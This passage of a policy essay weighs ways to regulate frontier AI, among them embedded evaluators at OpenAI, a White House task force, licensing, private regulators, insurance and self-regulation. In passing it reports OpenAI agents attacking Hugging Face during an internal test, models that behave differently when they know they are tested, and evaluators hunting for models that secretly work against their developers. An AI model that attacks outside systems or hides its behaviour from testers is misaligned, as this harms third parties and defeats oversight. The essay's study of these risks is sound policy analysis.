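A lawsuit can give a government more information than a voluntary scheme. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may dispute that number, and California hasn't proved its case. But a state that sues can ask a judge to order the company to hand over internal documents.

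### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
- METR will examine how well-behaved models are, and how well OpenAI monitors them, during its largest reinforcement learning run.
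- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of trained models.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Placing outside assessors inside a company is an improvement on testing a finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, following models through training, testing and internal use. OpenAI is giving them some of the source code, training data and monitoring systems its own researchers use, which government testers mostly can't see.

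The access still falls well short of an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, where employees message one another. Apollo's team must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

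The rules on publication matter just as much. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He also concludes that the programme breaks Altman's promise of employee-level access, and he is right on the published terms.

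The evaluators' independence depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. OpenAI chose all four, and the Associated Press notes that the big labs can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. METR's policy is not to take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. None of the four can stop a training run. They could report an alarming finding, but a lab that disliked the report could decline to renew the arrangement. OpenAI also counts the programme towards its promise of outside assessment under the White House Accord.

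### How an industry gains influence over its regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It rarely requires bribery, because companies care much more about the rules that affect them than individual members of the public do, so officials hear from companies far more often. AI companies can exert this influence through lobbying, campaign money, jobs, expertise and their role in the wider economy.

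In disclosures required by US law, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total. Meta reported about $24 million, more than twice CAISSI's annual budget, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

The campaign money is larger. Federal election filings show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Google, Apple and Meta also helped pay for Trump's new White House ballroom, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want more AI regulation. These payments don't prove that any donor bought a decision, but they give the donors a much better chance of being heard than a hospital that lost access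 to Fable has.

People also move between government and industry. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, who worked with him, were both venture capitalists. Scott Kupor, who now helps lead Trump's AI task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The firm has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

However, former lab employees don't always favour the labs. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, led safety work at the American testing centre from 2024 to 2026, and still advises it. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that AI companies should probably slow down now. But the testing centre may have to judge OpenAI's models while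 one of its advisers helps to govern OpenAI. A strict rule against holding both roles would remove this conflict, but it would also deprive the government of someone who understands the subject unusually well. The centre has already lost staff, and it can't easily match what labs pay.

Governments also depend on the companies for data centres and jobs. Britain signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 that covers investment in data centres and the use of AI in public services, while its institute tests OpenAI's models. The United States has far more at stake, because companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars this year. An official who delays a large lab's next model risks being blamed for a fall in share prices, even if the lab never complains.

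Capture by industry doesn't explain why the American government shut down Anthropic's models in June and banned the company from Pentagon work. Those actions suggest that a testing centre can lose its independence to politicians as well as to companies. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. It could as easily use a finding against a company that had annoyed the President. Supporters think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. They would have a better case if CAISSI published its results, because outsiders could then see whether the arrangement had changed them.

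### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced this task force on 4 October, five days after the Accord, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology. Vice-President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

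The Force coordinates federal agencies and makes recommendations, but it can't write binding rules or fine a lab. Some of its members run bodies that can punish companies, such as the FTC, but they already had those powers. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told it both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the old Atomic Energy Commission's.

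The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February to report to Trump. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the President's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological dangers, and control of models. Michael is designing a system for labs to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. According to Stan, the Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. The charter does propose examining whether labs should be legally required to report such incidents to the government. Requiring this would be the Force's most useful recommendation, though Congress would probably have to act on it.

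In October the Force's leaders told labs that they would not tolerate late reports. By 12 November they were talking about leniency, and news reports differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg reports that officials asked agencies to limit legal liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed, and CNA mentions protection for banks, power companies and other essential services that come forward. Relief makes sense for a hospital that an agent has attacked, because officials need to hear from it quickly, but giving it to the lab that lost control of the agent would remove one of the few penalties the lab faces, unless the offer applied only to labs that reported promptly and in full.

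Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress. A later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it. By early December its main results were the warning to labs, the study it had commissioned, and the dates it had agreed with the Accord's signatories. The Justice Department had also set up a companion task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, but its stated purpose doesn't include supervising the labs.

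### Making companies produce the evidence

Governments may be able to regulate frontier AI even if critics are right that they will never match the labs' expertise. Drug regulators don't match the drug companies' expertise either. In the United States, a company has to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people. It then pays for the trials and hands over the data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The company can't sell the drug without the agency's approval. Companies also pay fees that cover most of the cost of this system. The FDA therefore needs only enough experts to find flaws in the companies' evidence, which costs much less than producing it.

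Bank and nuclear regulators go further by putting their own staff inside companies. Federal examiners work full time in the largest American banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. A utility can't give those inspectors a list of approved employees or end the arrangement when it dislikes a report. Clayton has pointed to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models for managing AI risk, but Congress has given both agencies powers that the Force lacks.

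Examiners who work inside a company may not stay independent, even when they have legal authority. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. A reporting scheme like the one in American aviation could reveal near misses that AI labs now keep to themselves. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

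The comparison with these industries fails in some places. Drug regulators know what a good trial looks like, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model is safe. Unlike a drug, a model can also be aware that it is being tested, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that this awareness affects its behaviour. A lab could honestly report thousands of pages of results that did little to predict how the model would act later. The regulator also has to understand the evidence, which the Federal Aviation Administration failed to do with Boeing's 737 MAX.

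Drug trials also usually take years, while a lab may release several models in one year, so a slow review could be out of date before it ended. A drug in storage does no harm to the public, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that saw evidence only before a product launch would have seen it too late.

A shortage of experts is a weaker reason for waiting. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law didn't require the company to test the medicine for safety. The FDA could seize it only because it was labeled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. The next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them, though the FDA then had a small fraction of the scientists it has today.

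## How could authority be divided between companies and the state?

Legislators could have companies develop frontier AI and a public agency approve it, as they do for medicines, or they could divide authority in at least four other ways. The choice would matter a great deal in a case like Anthropic's in April 2026, where a company has finished a model that can break into widely used software and wants to give it to forty partners it has chosen. American law does not require the company to ask for permission first.

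| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | The legislature and the agency | The agency, or testers it authorises | The agency |
| Licensed private regulators | The state sets the results it wants, and private regulators write the detailed rules | The regulator a company has hired | That regulator, or the state behind it |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Legislators and courts decide who pays for harm, and insurers set conditions | The insurer | Nobody directly, but a company without cover may not operate |
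| Statutory self-regulatory body | The industry's body, with a public commission's approval | The body's examiners | The body, subject to the commission |
| Public ownership | The government or governments that own the project | Usually the owner | The owner |

### An agency that licenses models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the Fable shutdown, Amodei compares frontier models to airliners. He proposes requiring companies to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to a qualified outside tester. The tester would assess four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials could then block the release or reverse it later, but only because of those dangers.

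Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for disclosure laws. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so legislators might have required useless tests and missed the real dangers. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The two proposals differ in an important way, Khan points out, because OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

On 30 November Amodei extended his proposal to cover work inside the labs. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model and again before their own staff used it, and officials could stop either step. A model that was much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, to give people time to study it, and an agency could extend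 the wait. Rules on internal work would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which a rule about releases would not have covered.

Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own models and has postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, safety experts object that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful to control, also objects to the plan. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

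Aircraft certification is the best precedent, because an airliner is also a complicated product that its maker understands better than the regulator does. It also has the same main weakness, because a company with a finished product pushes hard for approval. Helen Toner, who heads a technology research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, suggests a way to avoid this in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. She proposes that a technically capable agency regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. No launch would then depend on the agency finishing quickly, and officials would also see unreleased models that staff could misuse or spies could steal.

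With quarterly visits, a company that finished training a model the day after an assessment could use it internally for almost three months before the next one. The law could close this gap by requiring the company to notify the agency whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities in tests.

Toner's approach also helps with the problem of which models to license. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that a model trained with a hundredth of a larger model's computing power might match it by using more computing power on each question. A smaller model could then be dangerous without reaching the licensing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers instead of particular models, as American law often does in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

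An agency would also need a way to make companies cooperate before they had anything to sell. Belfield proposes that a company submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear operators do for a power plant. A company that refused could lose permission to accumulate the chips it needed.

### Private regulators under a public supervisor

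Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would write detailed rules, test models and compete on price and quality. The government would audit them and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

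Private regulators could pay salaries closer to those at the labs and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. Amodei accepts this arrangement as an alternative to testing by a government agency.

Europe regulates medical devices in a similar way. A manufacturer hires a private certifier that a national authority has approved. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of a French company that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance and didn't test the implants, and French officials uncovered the fraud only in 2010.

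Companies may choose whichever regulator scrutinizes them least. A government can respond by assigning regulators to companies, or by requiring unannounced inspections, as the EU did after the implant scandal. Judging regulators by their results would be harder, because if a catastrophe is likely only once in fifty years, even a careless regulator could go decades without one.

California has enacted the nearest equivalent, though its scheme is voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says the scheme falls under the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January, it will provide for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and will require these organizations to have suitable expertise. Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates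 a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

SB 813 began as a much bolder bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave companies immunity from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model if a private regulator had certified it. Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but victims would have borne the losses from a certifier's mistakes. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit group, as the source of a later version that would have created a state standards commission. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed another version, which had a basic standard for obeying the law, an advanced standard for substantially exceeding its requirements, and procedures for suspending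 auditors.

A lab can legally ignore a voluntary scheme, so the scheme's effect depends on customers. A hospital or state agency could refuse to buy any model that a verification organisation hadn't assessed, and the register would at least help the buyer find a suitable auditor.

### Making companies pay for harm

A legislature could instead leave companies free to release what they like, make them pay for any damage their releases cause, and require them to insure against it. The insurance matters because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

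Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $500 million would halve that chance, saving the public an average of $1 billion a year. The company would save only $100 million a year, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to the $20 billion it is worth, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. If the law made the company insure against the full $200 billion, the safeguard would cut its fair premium from $2 billion to $1 billion a year, and buying it would save the company money.

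This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists. Otherwise, insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Trout says insurers can respond by leaving the company to pay part of any loss, inspecting it, charging more for risky behaviour, or refusing to cover it. But he also reports cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

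He therefore favours a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. They could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the company would be judging itself. He finds that insurance works best when victims don't have to prove carelessness, or when the law makes a single company responsible for the whole loss.

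Nuclear power is the best precedent for compulsory insurance, but it also shows the main weakness, which is that insurers can't easily price a disaster that has never happened. When Congress made nuclear cover compulsory in 1957, private insurers would offer only $60 million per plant. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability at the total. The public would have borne any damage above the cap, so the operator had less reason to prevent it.

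Trout replies that insurers have found ways to price other unfamiliar catastrophes, and examines nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. An insurer could start with modest cover and increase it as it learned more. But no insurer could compensate people for a disaster that destroyed most of the economy, so insurance can't replace a power to stop the most dangerous models.

Amodei would keep liability alongside licensing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants companies to remain liable even if they have followed the safety rules. Companies would then still have a reason to prevent accidents after receiving a certificate, which avoids the problem with the original SB 813. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants liability rules and a government power to halt models, according to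 Lau and colleagues.

### A self-regulatory body with legal powers

American securities firms largely police themselves, but under a law that gives the government the final word. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. FINRA drafts rules and sends them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which asks for public comments and approves or rejects them. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

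An AI version would be much stronger than INPO, which has no legal power of its own. It could also let labs coordinate their pace without breaking competition law. Private safety pacts carry enough legal risk that lawyers publish guides to limiting it, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). In 1975, the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not use competition law against stock-exchange members who had fixed their commissions, because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's supervision. Such protection can also hurt customers, since the fixed commissions had kept their prices high.

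The biggest weakness of self-regulation is that companies may go easy on one another. In an interview with Axios, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compared this to letting players referee their own match and argued that "regulation should never come from industry". Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and its examiners never uncovered his fraud. But the SEC also missed it despite repeated tips, so the failure was not unique to self-regulation.

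People from outside the industry hold most of the seats on FINRA's board, and the SEC can change FINRA's rules. A body for frontier AI would need those protections even more. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can dominate it, but an AI body might have only six members, all of whom would know which competitor a proposed rule would hurt.

American courts might also limit an AI self-regulator's power to stop a company. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI self-regulator would therefore need a public commission that could act within hours in an emergency.

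### Public ownership

A government could build frontier models itself. The mildest version of this is a public laboratory, shared between countries, that works alongside the companies. Twelve European states founded CERN, a shared physics laboratory, in 1954, and each member state has one vote on its council. A similar AI laboratory could train models for science, publish its safety research and give officials experience of the work. But it would have no authority over private companies. To keep up with OpenAI's spending on compute, it would also need far more money than CERN, which spends well under $2 billion a year.

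Belfield proposes a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. They would start with a pilot project, increase the funding if it worked, and then merge the remaining frontier projects into it. They would train models at sites with very strong security. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, and less prone to misuse, than one run by a large company or a single state. The last step would be to seek agreements with rival powers.

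The fullest form of state control would be for one government to take over the labs. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed nuclear technology and regulated its safety. Congress could reduce that conflict of interest this time by having a separate agency regulate safety. A president would need Congress to agree to the takeover. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it without Congress's approval.

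### One hacking model and forty partners

None of these designs yet exists in full for frontier AI, so the speeds below are rough estimates.

| Design | Who decides about the forty partners | On what evidence | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | The agency | Tests with the safeguards off, and the company's security | Weeks, if the law sets a deadline | The company, to a court |
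| Licensed private regulators | The regulator the company hired | Its own tests, measured against the state's targets | Days or weeks | The company, to the state supervisor |
| Compulsory insurance | The company, if its insurer agrees | Estimated losses, and inspections of the company and its partners | Days, or longer for an unfamiliar danger | The company can dispute its contract, and victims can sue afterwards |
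| Statutory self-regulatory body | The company, within the body's rules | The company's records and the examiners' findings | Days if a rule exists, months if not | The company, to the commission and then a court |
| Nationalised project | Government officials | Internal tests, probably secret | Hours | Nobody, unless the law creates a right |

The last column shows that a hospital outside the forty can't appeal under any of the designs as they stand. The power to block a release doesn't settle who should get the model. Legislators could fill this gap by making approval depend on published selection criteria, such as priority for people who maintain shared software, and by letting an independent panel hear complaints from those left out.

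Insurance would help the hospital least. An insurer wants to avoid claims, so it would prefer partners with excellent security, such as large banks. If criminals broke into a hospital that had never received the model, the hospital would normally have no claim against the company, so the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the break-in.

The self-regulatory body would have a conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft both joined Anthropic's real programme and also develop models. If they sat on the body's board, they could help write the rules for a product they wanted to use and had to compete against. Permanent staff with a duty of confidentiality should therefore handle individual cases.

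Officials who owned the model might prefer not to share it at all. Intelligence agencies spy by using software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and a model that finds thousands of these flaws would be more useful to the agencies if nobody fixed them. In 2017 somebody leaked a tool for breaking into Windows that, according to Microsoft, came from the National Security Agency. Attackers soon used it in WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. A company that sells to the owners of vulnerable computers has a stronger commercial reason to get the flaws fixed.

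Toner's version of licensing would change the timing most. Officials might already have examined the model while the company was still using it internally, so they could discuss the partners before the model was ready. Under California's SB 813, the company could ask for an independent assessment or send the model out without one.

### Would the largest companies benefit?

When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint in November. He argued, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that only labs with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the established companies would end up writing them.

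A high threshold for regulation would reduce the burden on start-ups, because most would never reach it. Belfield expects compliance to cost little compared with training a frontier model. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would mostly slow whichever company was ahead, which should help its rivals catch up.

The complaint is stronger against the self-regulatory body and the jointly owned insurer. If established labs could vote on whether to admit or insure a new competitor, they could keep it out of the market. The law would have to guarantee membership and coverage to any company that met published standards, and let rejected companies appeal to somebody outside the industry.

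### Losing ground to China

Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. A 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the company could sell the new model in the meantime and continue its research with older ones. Licensing could take longer if the agency was slow, while insurance would add little delay unless the insurer refused cover.

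InfoCom reports that he wants to protect the lead by other means, blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and stopping Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. President Trump has instead cited Chinese competition as a reason for lighter rules.

American policy on chips weakens Trump's argument. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped its shipments. But sales on that scale could have reduced the American lead more than a few weeks of testing would.

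### Who restrains the officials?

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy, but not how to ensure that the officials who could switch it off are trustworthy. This is unfair to the June essay, which asks for protection against favouritism and warns that a government could use AI for mass surveillance or to command an army of drones that would never refuse an unlawful order. But Amodei leaves the details of that protection to others, and those details matter a great deal given how officials treated Anthropic in June.

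The risk of political abuse grows with the number of jobs one agency does. If the same agency writes the standard, runs the test and decides the case, a hostile president needs to control only that agency. Separate testers who publish their results would make abuse easier to spot. A self-regulatory body would put some distance between politicians and companies, and insurers would add more, although neither could protect a company from export controls. A nationalised project offers the least protection, since the government would own the most capable models and also have the power to stop them.

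### Which designs need other countries?

A country can adopt any of the first four designs alone, and it can nationalise its own labs. It can also make foreign companies follow its rules if they want to sell there, as the EU does. Only a shared international laboratory or Belfield's allied partnership needs an agreement between countries from the start.

No country can use these designs to control a foreign model whose weights anyone can download, and users can retrain such a model to remove its built-in restrictions. Adam Gleave, who runs the research company FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor or restrict models while people are using them, such as checks by cloud providers. Some commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running its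 own model.

National rules still have some value because, at present, the most capable models usually appear first in the United States. If an American regulator delayed the release of a hacking model until software makers had fixed the flaws it found, their customers would be safer when a foreign lab released a similar model, which the regulator couldn't prevent.

Belfield's international agency would start from national regulators. The testing institutes that several countries have already set up would first run evaluations together, then agree on common safeguards, and later monitor whether each country enforced them. Inspections of data centres would begin as a trial. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.
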